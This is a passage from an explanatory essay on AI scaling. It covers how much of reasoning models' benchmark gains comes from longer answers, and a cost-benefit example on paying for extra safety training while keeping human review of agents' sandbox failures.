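| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
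|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The exact shares depend on the log-linear form. On MATH Level 5, the reasoning model wrote answers up to 30 times as long, so the line rises by about 5.7 points per doubling of length. Even with its extra reasoning switched off, the model wrote about twice as much as the base model, so comparing the two at equal length means extending the line one doubling beyond the data. If the true curve were flat there, the gain at equal length would be about 12 points, and the share from longer answers would fall to 66%.

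Ord's main conclusion would still hold with that change. He also notes that the line can't stay straight near 0% or 100%, and reports that longer answers still explained more of the gain when he used a sigmoid. But the estimate comes from one pair of models, and his assumption about the base model could be wrong.

His argument about compute applies more widely. Reinforcement learning started as a tiny part of total training compute, so developers could expand it greatly before it affected the total much. Suppose it accounts for 1 unit out of 100, and each tenfold increase brings the same gain, as the log-linear form implies. The first tenfold increase adds 9 units, the next 90 and the one after that 900. Releases could improve quickly during the early increases and then stall because developers lack the compute for the next one, even though the learning curve is still log-linear. The same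 could happen to safety training that starts with little compute.

### Buying training and removing safeguards

A developer can go wrong by expecting gains that never come, or by abandoning a method at a ceiling that a new recipe would lift. The opening example weighed a similar pair of mistakes within one training run. Across releases, the second mistake is harder to discover. The next sound test will expose an overly optimistic forecast, but a developer who stops training because of an overly pessimistic one may never learn that it was wrong. The ceilings that Khatri and colleagues fitted to mathematics runs changed with the recipe, in one case simply because of higher numerical precision, so a plateau is weak evidence against a whole method.

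How confident a developer must be in a forecast depends on the decision. Suppose agents will face 10,000 situations like the sandbox tests, and the developer expects that doubling the relevant training will either leave the failure rate at 3.1% or cut it to 0.25%. Each uncaught failure costs $1,000. Human review and the extra training would each cost $50,000, and review would catch half of the failures.

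If the review stays in place, a fall in the rate to 0.25% would prevent about 142 uncaught failures, so the training is worth buying if the chance of that fall is above about 35%. Cancelling the review in advance saves $50,000 but lets through about 12 more failures if the rate falls and 155 more if it doesn't, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of the fall is above about 74%. A developer who thinks the chance is 50% should therefore buy the training and keep the review until a new test shows that the rate has fallen.

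Developers could make these chances much easier to estimate by collecting data that releases don't provide. They could train one base model with a quarter, half, all and twice the usual amount of safety data, which would give a real learning curve to fit with the procedure in the previous section. Running each new version of a test on older models would separate changes in the test from changes in the models. Companies could also publish the amount of safety training behind each release, even if only relative to the previous one, so that outsiders wouldn't have to guess the values on the horizontal axis.
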